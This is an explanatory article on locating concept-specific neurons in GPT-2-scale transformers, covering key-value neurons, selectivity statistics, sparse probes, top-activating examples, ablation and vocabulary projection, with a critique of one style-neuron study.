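# Locating Concept-Specific Neurons in GPT-2-Scale Transformers

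## What a neuron in GPT-2 is and what attributing a behaviour to it means

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network gets from the text to those probabilities. One fairly old approach is to look at single neurons, the smallest units of the network's computation, and check whether any corresponds to something a person can name, such as insults, female pronouns or the choice between "a" and "an". A developer who knew which neurons caused an unwanted behaviour could monitor them or switch them off. However, it is far from obvious that single neurons match nameable concepts this neatly.

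Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept pages whose links had earned at least 3 points from other users, which left about 8 million documents. The models learned only to predict the next token in this text, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of 50,257. GPT-2 never had the later training that teaches chat models to refuse requests.

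### The residual stream and the layers

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It turns each input token into a vector, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then reads these vectors and changes them only by adding its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because layers have no other way to pass information on. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and gives higher probabilities to tokens with higher products.

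Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at "her" can pick up information from the vector at "Mary" ten words earlier. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, process each position separately, using what attention has already moved there. They contain the neurons and hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers.

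### The neuron as a key vector and a value vector

Call the vector that reaches an MLP layer x. Apart from a few constants, the layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Neuron i has two weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide. Its *key vector* kᵢ determines when it fires. The layer takes the dot product of kᵢ with the layer's input x, which is large when x points in much the same direction as kᵢ, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The result is the neuron's *activation*, mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x), which is one number for each token position in the input text. The neuron then adds its *value vector* vᵢ, multiplied by mᵢ, to the residual stream. Because vᵢ is fixed, x affects only the size and occasionally the sign of what the neuron adds.

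The sign matters because GPT-2's nonlinearity is the GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. An input of 3 comes out as 2.996 and an input of −3 as −0.004, but −1 comes out as −0.16. So a neuron that is "off" often still adds a small negative multiple of its value vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-2 model before and after further training, and traced part of the change to the combined effect of a great many of these small contributions.

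The words "key" and "value" come from an analogy with a lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested this analogy on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. In this interpretation, the key matches a pattern in the text so far, and the value makes the tokens that tend to follow it more likely. An especially clear example is a neuron in layer 15 that fires on text such as "owing in large" and whose value vector promotes the token "part" most. "Part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 training texts on which that neuron fired most strongly.

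A neuron's effect on a token's score is easy to compute because everything after the nonlinearity is addition. Let u be the stored vector of some token. When neuron i adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, the token's score changes by mᵢ (u · vᵢ), and its probability relative to a token whose score the neuron doesn't change is multiplied by the exponential of that amount. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, separate u · vᵢ, which depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, from mᵢ, which changes with the input but is the same for every vocabulary token. If u · vᵢ is 0.5, an activation of 3 makes the token e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable relative to the unaffected token, while an activation of −0.1 makes it about 5% less probable. Ranking the whole vocabulary by u · vᵢ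 shows which tokens the neuron promotes. In GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens are sometimes closely related. For example, those for one value vector include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

The formula omits the bias terms. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the full version, which adds a constant to each neuron's kᵢ · x, shifting the point at which the neuron starts to fire. It also adds one fixed vector to the layer's output that belongs to no neuron. The formula also omits the rescaling (layer normalization) that GPT-2 applies to the stream before each layer. Geva and colleagues checked in 2022 that their findings hold with the rescaling included.

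### The four sizes, and why researchers still use them

In every GPT-2 model, each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The total number of MLP neurons is the number per layer multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer (hidden width) | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
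| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

Older papers sometimes refer to the small and medium models as the 117-million and 345-million models, because OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters and later corrected the figures. The bare name "GPT-2" is more confusing. Radford and colleagues reserve it for the largest model, Lee and colleagues use it for the medium one, and Geva and colleagues, in 2022, use it for the small one in some experiments and the medium one in others. An address such as "layer 19, neuron 770" therefore identifies a neuron only if the reader knows which model it belongs to.

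These models are tiny and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers keep using them, mainly because they are convenient. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, under the permissive MIT licence. Running them costs almost nothing, and a single academic can even train one from scratch. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), for example, each training run of a model of the GPT-2 small class used one GPU. TransformerLens, a free library whose introductory example loads GPT-2 small, lets researchers record, delete or overwrite any activation inside the model while it runs.

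Researchers can also draw on earlier work on GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* provides a short description, written by GPT-4, of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, along with a tool for browsing them. The public website Neuronpedia has a page for each neuron in GPT-2 small. A newcomer with a hunch about a neuron can look it up in a minute, which is not true of most models. However, showing that a finding about GPT-2 carries over to a model thousands of times larger requires separate evidence.

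### Why the neuron is a natural unit

There is a reason to expect a single neuron, rather than a blend of forty, to represent something: the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from other directions in activation space. Nothing else in the formula gives a reason to expect this.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their dot products for some input are 1 and −1. To keep the arithmetic easy, we use ReLU instead of GELU. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the activations are (1, 0). If we rotate the pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A neuron's number carries no meaning, because renumbering the neurons in a layer does not affect the model, but rotating the axes generally does change it.

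If we ignore layer normalization, we can rotate GPT-2's residual stream without changing the model's predictions, as long as we also rotate every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. The stream's 768 coordinates are in this sense arbitrary, so there is no point in looking for the meaning of coordinate 412. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a *privileged basis*, and use the word "neuron" only for axes of that kind.

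*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines the finding that, in real transformers, some coordinates of the stream do behave differently from random directions. Its experiments rule out layer normalization, the obvious candidate, and tentatively point to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. The case for neurons still holds, but the contrast between neurons and stream coordinates is less clear than the algebra suggests.

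A privileged basis makes it more likely that the features a model represents will align with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found neurons much harder to interpret than they had reason to expect, given that the nonlinearity favours alignment and that four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream leave plenty of room for it. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which fired on clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

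### Concepts, features and selectivity

A *concept* is a property of text that a researcher names in advance, such as toxicity. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has named it. Concepts and features need not match. For example, a model might represent swearing, contempt and sexual insult separately and have no single representation of toxicity, so a researcher searching for "the toxicity neuron" would be looking for something that does not exist.

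Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three in *Toy Models*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as well as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a program that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They tentatively settle on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to GPT-2 because the larger network is hypothetical.

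*Selectivity* is easier to define, because it doesn't require a theory of what the model represents. It is how strongly a neuron's activation separates inputs that have a concept from inputs that lack it. One simple measure is how often the activation is higher on a randomly chosen toxic text than on a randomly chosen harmless one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores about 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

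A neuron that is highly selective for one concept may still fire on something else entirely. Elhage and colleagues call a neuron *monosemantic* if it responds to a single feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small may be an example of a polysemantic neuron. Neuronpedia shows two automatic descriptions of it. GPT-4 Turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's combines mentions of a particular basketball player with runs of repeated numerals. The neuron may respond to all of these, or one or both descriptions may be bad; neither has a score. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

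### Three claims in "the toxicity neuron"

Someone who calls a unit "the toxicity neuron" may mean that it *detects* toxic text, so its activation is higher on toxic text than on other text. They may mean that it *promotes* toxic words, so its value vector makes them more probable whenever it fires. Or they may mean that the behaviour *depends* on it, so GPT-2 would write less toxic text without it. None of these claims implies another, but people easily confuse them because in the simplest picture one neuron does all three.

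The standard test of dependence is *ablation*, in which the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and checks how the output changes. In a hypothetical example, the neuron is in a middle layer of GPT-2 small, and the model produces a toxic continuation 40% of the time on a set of prompts, some abusive and some polite. Three versions of this neuron, with invented numbers, show how the claims differ.

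| Version of the neuron | Activation on abusive prompts | Activation on polite prompts | u · v for a typical insult | Toxic continuations: intact model → neuron set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detects | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 40% → 40% |
| Only promotes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 40% → 40% |
| Only needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 40% → 15% |

The neuron that only detects has a key vector that matches insults. Its value vector makes a closing quotation mark more likely, because insults on the web often appear inside quotations. The neuron's activation would be an excellent signal of toxic text, but removing the neuron would not make the model's output less toxic.

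The neuron that only promotes has a value vector that promotes insults and a key vector that matches a rare kind of song lyric. None of the prompts activate it, so it has no effect on them, but a researcher who read only its output weights would rank it as a likely cause of the behaviour.

The neuron that is needed for insults but doesn't directly produce them fires on the word "you", in compliments and abuse alike. A few neurons in later layers produce the insults, and they need its signal before they can fire. Ablating the first neuron therefore makes insults less frequent, and very likely compliments too, which is a good reason to check what else an ablation damages. The result also depends on the replacement value. This neuron's average activation on the prompts is 2.0, and if the researcher substitutes that average instead of zero, nothing changes and the neuron looks irrelevant.

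These examples are exaggerated, but the gaps between the claims exist in real models. In the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues compared the token each neuron promoted most with the word that came next in the text on which the neuron fired most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and agreement reached only about 3.5% in the upper layers, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test is strict because it requires the exact word. A neuron could fire on insults and promote other insults, yet fail every time. The result therefore doesn't show that detecting and promoting are unrelated, but it does show that nobody can infer one from the other.

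How strongly a neuron fires can also change while the words it promotes stay the same. After Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic, the value vectors that promote toxic words were practically unchanged, but their neurons' activations had dropped.

Oskin gives some reason to think that a neuron could plausibly act only through other neurons. In models of the GPT-2 small class, the output of the MLP layers is at roughly 85 degrees to the final prediction through most of the network, so it has almost no direct effect on that prediction. The angle falls only over the last four layers, to about 55 degrees. These measurements are of whole layers, and individual neurons may well be exceptions. Still, a middle-layer neuron that matters probably has much of its effect through later layers, and inspecting the tokens it most directly promotes would miss that effect.

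The claim that a behaviour depends on one neuron may be the least likely of the three to hold, because so many neurons are active at once. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in that layer.

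## What neuron activations show about the concept a neuron detects

Detection is the easiest to check of the three things people may mean by "the toxicity neuron". A researcher runs the model on text, records how strongly each neuron fires, and looks for neurons that fire more when the concept is present. This doesn't require analyzing the weights or intervening on the model. The search nearly always produces a list of neurons, but working out what they actually respond to is harder.

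### From labelled texts to a ranked list

The search starts with two collections of text, one with the concept and one without, and the second needs as much care as the first. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for a politician neuron. If the collection without the concept consists of random words, very few of them will concern people, so a neuron that fires on anybody's name will look like a politician neuron. If it consists entirely of other people's names, a neuron for politics in general, which would also fire on "The Democratic Party", will look like a politician neuron too.

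The researcher then runs the model on every text and stores the activations. For GPT-2 small, 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each yield about 3.7 billion activations. To compare whole texts, most researchers *pool* over tokens, reducing each neuron's activations on a text to one number. The mean suits properties of a whole passage, such as its language, and the maximum suits properties that may depend on one word, such as an insult. This choice can change which of two neurons ranks higher. If a neuron's activation is 4 on one token of a 20-token text and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2 and its maximum is 4. A neuron that stays at 0.5 throughout has a higher mean but a lower maximum. The maximum also tends to rise with the length of the text, so the two collections should contain texts of similar length.

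Averaging a neuron's activations over a passage hides which tokens it fired on, so a neuron that fires only on French nouns looks like a neuron for French in general. Some studies keep only the activation at the last token, where attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does this for MLP neurons, using the value before the nonlinearity, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) does it for coordinates of the residual stream.

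Each neuron now has one number per text, and the researcher needs a score for how well these numbers separate the two collections. Let aᵢ be the neuron's pooled activation on text i, P the set of texts with the concept, and N the set without it. The simplest score is the difference of means:

Δ = (1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} aᵢ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i∈N} aᵢ

This favours neurons whose activations are large in general. A neuron that averages 2.0 on one collection and 1.0 on the other beats a neuron that averages 0.3 and 0.1, even if the louder one varies so much from text to text that the difference is barely visible. *Cohen's d* corrects for this by dividing by the spread within the collections:

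d = Δ / s, where s² = [(|P| − 1)s_P² + (|N| − 1)s_N²] / (|P| + |N| − 2)

Here s_P and s_N are the standard deviations of the activations in each collection. If the standard deviation is 4 for the loud neuron and 0.1 for the quiet one, their values of d are 0.25 and 2, so the quiet neuron now ranks higher.

A value of d converts roughly to the previous section's measure of selectivity, the share of pairs in which the text with the concept gets the higher activation. Statisticians call this share AUROC, and one of the toxicity experiments described later ranks neurons by it. If the activations for texts with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 corresponds to 56%, a d of 1 to 76% and a d of 2 to 92%.

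Many studies also report a significance test, often Welch's t-test:

t = Δ / √(s_P²/|P| + s_N²/|N|)

The t-statistic shows how confident one can be that the true difference isn't zero, not how large the difference is. With n texts in each collection, t is d√(n/2). A small d of 0.1 therefore gives a t of 0.7 with 100 texts per collection and 2.2 with 1,000, and anything above about 2 passes the usual threshold of p < 0.05. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* avoids this threshold by ranking units by t and keeping the top 1%. *Psychological Concept Neurons* instead uses *average precision*, which is calculated by sorting all the texts by activation, finding the share of texts so far that have the concept at each text that has it, and averaging those shares.

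The last step is to rank the neurons and check the best ones on fresh texts. This check matters because GPT-2 small has so many neurons that about 1,800 would pass p < 0.05 by chance even if none had anything to do with the concept.

### Sparse probes

Several neurons together may pick out a concept that none of them picks out alone. To look for such groups, researchers use a *sparse probe*, a simple classifier that may draw on at most k neurons:

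probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼaⱼ)), where S contains at most k neurons

Fitting the weights wⱼ and the constant b is easy, but choosing S is hard because even one layer of GPT-2 small contains about 4.8 billion sets of three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts with an optimizer that can prove its choice is the best, given enough time. They searched for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is an open family of models with the same general design as GPT-2.

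Each probe's score is its F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Precision* is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences that the probe detects. In the best layer for each concept, the single neuron with the largest difference of means reached an average F1 of 0.832, while a random neuron reached 0.573. The optimizer did no better, at 0.831, and took about 180 times as long. Eight random neurons reached 0.755, so a fairly good probe score is weak evidence that the probe's neurons are special.

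In the middle layers, some neurons fired almost only on French text, others on patent documents or code in one programming language. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Neurons in early layers were less specific. Three of them fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The search for a neuron that detects false statements failed. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and the researchers suspected that it was detecting unexpected words.

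When one neuron detects a concept poorly but three together detect it well, there are at least two explanations. The model may represent the concept in superposition, across neurons that each respond to several concepts. Or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones. A model with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would need all three to pick out living female soccer players, even though each neuron responds to only one concept.

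Researchers often use the same probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that a strong probe can then make a poor ranking look good. It also shows that the information a probe can extract differs from the information the model uses.

Researchers can find selective neurons in GPT-2 without choosing a concept first. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights, and looked for neurons that fired on the same tokens in every copy. Across 100 million tokens, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) met their threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, one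 fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between different model families, including GPT-2, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in neurons produced only three to five times as many matches, although the matched neurons became more selective. GPT-2 therefore does have clean detectors, but they are probably uncommon. The number of matches doesn't measure how many there are, because a neuron can be a clean detector in one copy of a model and have no counterpart in another.

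### Rare concepts

A neuron can score very well for a concept even when most of its firings are on tokens without that concept. Suppose a concept marks 0.1% of tokens, and a neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and 1% of the rest. In a million tokens, the neuron fires on 900 of the 1,000 that have the concept and on 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of its 10,890 firings, about 8%, are on the concept.

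Researchers often test a neuron on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, which hides the problem. On such a test, the same neuron has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94, but its F1 on the original text is 0.15. Its AUROC is about 95% in both cases because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is. For even half of the neuron's firings on the original text to be on the concept, its firing rate on other tokens would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

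In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted its firings on all tokens, paper titles accounted for less than half, and the rest were section titles. The neuron was quite coherent, but they had described it too narrowly.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how well 18 scores catch mistakes like this. They took labels that fitted a neuron, then either deleted half of them at random or added an equal number of false ones. A useful score should get worse in both cases. After the deletions, the difference of means fell for only about 60% of neurons. Deleting labels at random hardly changes the average over the texts that keep them, and when a concept is rare, the texts that lose their labels are too few to noticeably change the average over the unlabelled texts.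 AUROC has the same weakness. F1 and ordinary correlation passed both tests, and the version of average precision described above narrowly failed one.

The difference of means is good at finding neurons related to a given concept, which is why it did well at choosing neurons for probes, but it is bad at showing whether that concept is the right description of a neuron.

### Top-activating examples

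The quickest way to guess what a neuron detects is to read the ten or twenty texts on which it fires most strongly, and OpenAI's automatic descriptions also rely on such examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that these examples can be badly misleading. BERT is a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. The top sentences for its unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs when the texts came from the website Quora. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and missed the other two.

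The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. However, the top sentences for random directions, which combine all the units in arbitrary proportions, showed patterns 82% of the time.

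Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to have vectors close together, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top examples.

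These units are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, its counterpart of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect one such coordinate to be meaningful than one MLP neuron. The tie between units and random directions may therefore not hold for MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that single MLP neurons in the early layers of a Pythia model detected two-word phrases better than random blends did. Reading only the top examples can also mislead for MLP neurons. One MLP neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires on a wide range of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

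Relying on top examples also makes overly broad labels more likely. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on dogs and cats but no other animals. The label "animals" fits all its top examples, and the mistake becomes clear only when other animals, such as bears and flamingos, fail to activate the neuron. It helps to sample texts from the whole range of activations and to use several datasets. Another check is to compute the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for some apparent athlete neurons, they found that most responded to a sport in general, and that the "hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

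### A search for literary style in GPT-2 medium

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the whole procedure to GPT-2 medium and then tested whether the neurons it found were needed. The texts with the concept were chunks of Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, and those without it were chunks of GPT-4's imitation of the story. Enkhbayar averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in a chunk and computed Cohen's d and Welch's t for the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers. Mean activation differed significantly between the two collections for 27,122 of these neurons (83%).

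Five out of six neurons pass this test, so it hardly narrows the search. Chance would account for only about 1,600 of them, so most of these differences are presumably real, but they can be tiny. With 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of GPT-4, a d of 0.22 is enough for p < 0.05. If each Melville chunk were paired with a GPT-4 chunk, a neuron with that d would fire more strongly on the Melville chunk in only 56% of pairs. The two collections also differ in many ways besides literary quality, including vocabulary, period and author.

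Enkhbayar then had the model continue passages from the story while setting some of the top neurons in layer 21 to zero. If those neurons produced the style, the style score should have dropped. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4% and zeroing five lowered it by 8.0%, but zeroing ten raised it by 10.8% and zeroing 50 raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar suggests that the neurons may suppress literary writing.

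That is possible, but the evidence is very thin. The score combines the share of short words, sentence length and comma density, so a damaged model that produced rambling text in short words would score well. The paper used only three prompts and reports no comparison with zeroing 50 random neurons, so the improvement may not depend on which neurons were zeroed. When Enkhbayar zeroed neurons in two, three or four layers at once, the score got worse each time.

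The paper is also inconsistent. The text gives the largest d as 1.4, in layer 18, while the tables give 3.12, in layer 21. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d of 1.4 means ranking 84% of pairs correctly, and 3.12 means 99%. The text puts the average size of d at about 0.1, while the table puts it at 0.45. With an average of 0.1, at most 45% of neurons could exceed 0.22, so that average can't be right if 83% of neurons are significant. The method section specifies a significance threshold of about 10⁻⁸, but the headline count uses the much looser 0.05.

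The count of 156 chunks also seems too high. A 14,000-word story should yield about 50 chunks of the stated length and overlap. To get 156, neighbouring chunks would have to share around three quarters of their text. The t-test assumes the chunks are independent, so heavy overlap would make the differences look more certain than they are.

The study illustrates how few neurons a significance test rules out. It does not support the assumption that neurons selective for a style are the ones that produce it, and it is not enough to conclude that GPT-2 has neurons that suppress good prose.

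### Selective neurons that the model may not need

Better-controlled experiments support the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. In 16 models of 3 to 90 billion parameters, they set the most responsive 1% of units to zero and tested the models on related tasks. This did not lower performance significantly more than zeroing random units. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least responsive units lowered performance the most.

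These results are also limited because the units were coordinates of the layers' outputs instead of MLP neurons, and there were only ten stories of each kind, so the search may have picked the wrong units. Earlier work with the same method found that zeroing "language network" units badly damaged a model's language abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that this could be because the method picked a few outlier units, whose removal may harm the model's abilities in general.

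Some selective neurons clearly affect a model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%, while its error on other text barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Zeroing single neurons selective for a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer.

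Researchers looking for neurons that affect the output can rank them by estimated effect instead of by activation. The two rankings can produce quite different lists. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched for Chinese and English neurons and measured how much more removing them hurt the matching language. With neurons ranked by estimated effect, the extra damage was clear for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only 5. With neurons ranked by activation, it was clear for each language in 7 of the 9 models tested.

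In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ranked GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons by their estimated effect on the model's tendency to continue "Gary scared Anna because" with "he" and "Gary feared Anna because" with "she". On held-out sentences, the expected pronoun scored an average of 0.60 higher than the other. Zeroing the top five neurons cut this lead to 0.24, while zeroing five random neurons left it at 0.60.

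## What the weights show about a neuron's inputs and outputs

The detection methods in the previous section depend on the choice of text, so a different dataset can change what a neuron seems to detect. A neuron's weights are the same for every input, and a researcher can study them with little or no text. But weights alone don't show how often or how strongly a neuron fires.

### The tokens a value vector promotes

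The usual way to read a neuron's output is *vocabulary projection*, which ranks tokens by u · v, as described in the first section. Multiplying the vocabulary matrix, whose rows are the stored token vectors, by the value vector gives every token's score at once. The tokens that the neuron suppresses most are at the bottom of the ranking. Geva and colleagues used the method on their Wikipedia model in 2020 and on GPT-2 in 2022, and researchers have since used it to find value vectors that promote toxic words.

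To test whether the resulting lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students examine the top 30 tokens for 120 randomly chosen value vectors in GPT-2 small. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. About 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For patterns of meaning rather than grammar, the figures were 24.9% and 4%. The students probably missed some patterns, since many tokens are word fragments shown without context. Even so, most of the top tokens fitted no pattern, so the drinks example is tidier than a typical list.

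The distribution of a neuron's effects across the whole vocabulary is informative too. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found *prediction neurons*, which promote a few related tokens and barely affect the rest. One promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. *Suppression neurons* do the reverse, and one of them makes tokens containing an opening parenthesis less likely. *Partition neurons* divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

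Guessing a neuron's inputs from its outputs is risky. Suppression neurons, which make a set of tokens such as years less likely, fire far more often when the next token does belong to that set, though one would expect the opposite from their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and so correct for overconfidence earlier in the model.

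A neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list and suppresses those at the top. Geva and colleagues found that such neurons are sometimes among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output in GPT-2.

### What the ranking leaves out

Vocabulary projection treats a value vector as if it went straight from the neuron to the final dot products. This is nearly true for neurons in the last MLP layer, but neurons in earlier MLP layers have other layers between them and the final dot products.

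In early layers, the residual stream may not represent predictions in a form that the vocabulary matrix can decode. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) projected GPT-2 small's whole residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer. After the first layer, the top token was the correct next token 3.0% of the time. Applying a translation learned for that layer before the vocabulary matrix raised this to 9.0%. After the second-to-last layer, the two figures were much closer, at 34.4% without a translation and 37.3% with one. These results are for the whole stream, but they suggest that projection misses much of what early neurons contribute.

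Early neurons are also hard to interpret because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. If an early value vector resembles the vector for "coffee", the ranking looks the same whether the value vector makes the word "coffee" more likely or just records that the text is about coffee, for later layers to use.

Some neurons act mainly by changing what an attention head does. A head's output is an average of information from the positions it attends to, with weights that add up to one. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the first token of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the median head copies about 19 times less from that token than from an average one, so attending to it practically switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to control this switch. When they removed one layer-4 neuron's positive activations from the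 input to a layer-5 head (counting layers from 0), the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. They found the neuron by comparing value vectors with the head's own weights, a comparison that projecting onto the vocabulary does not make.

The final normalization hides a different kind of effect. Before GPT-2 scores the tokens, it subtracts the mean of the final vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation s. Apart from constants, the score of a token with stored vector u is

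score = u · (x − mean(x)) / s

A neuron that increases s shrinks all the differences between scores. If one token leads another by 2 points, it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. If s rises by 25%, the lead falls to 1.6 points, and the token is only about 5 times as probable. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, but the model becomes less confident.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how this is possible in GPT-2 small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The vocabulary matrix shrinks about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost to zero, and the value vectors of six *entropy neurons* lie almost entirely within those dimensions.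 (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.) These neurons can therefore make the final vector longer without favouring any token.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. They did this once with s free to change and once with s held at its original value. Holding s fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three such neurons substantially changes the loss of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Vocabulary projection would have ranked these neurons among the least important in the last layer.

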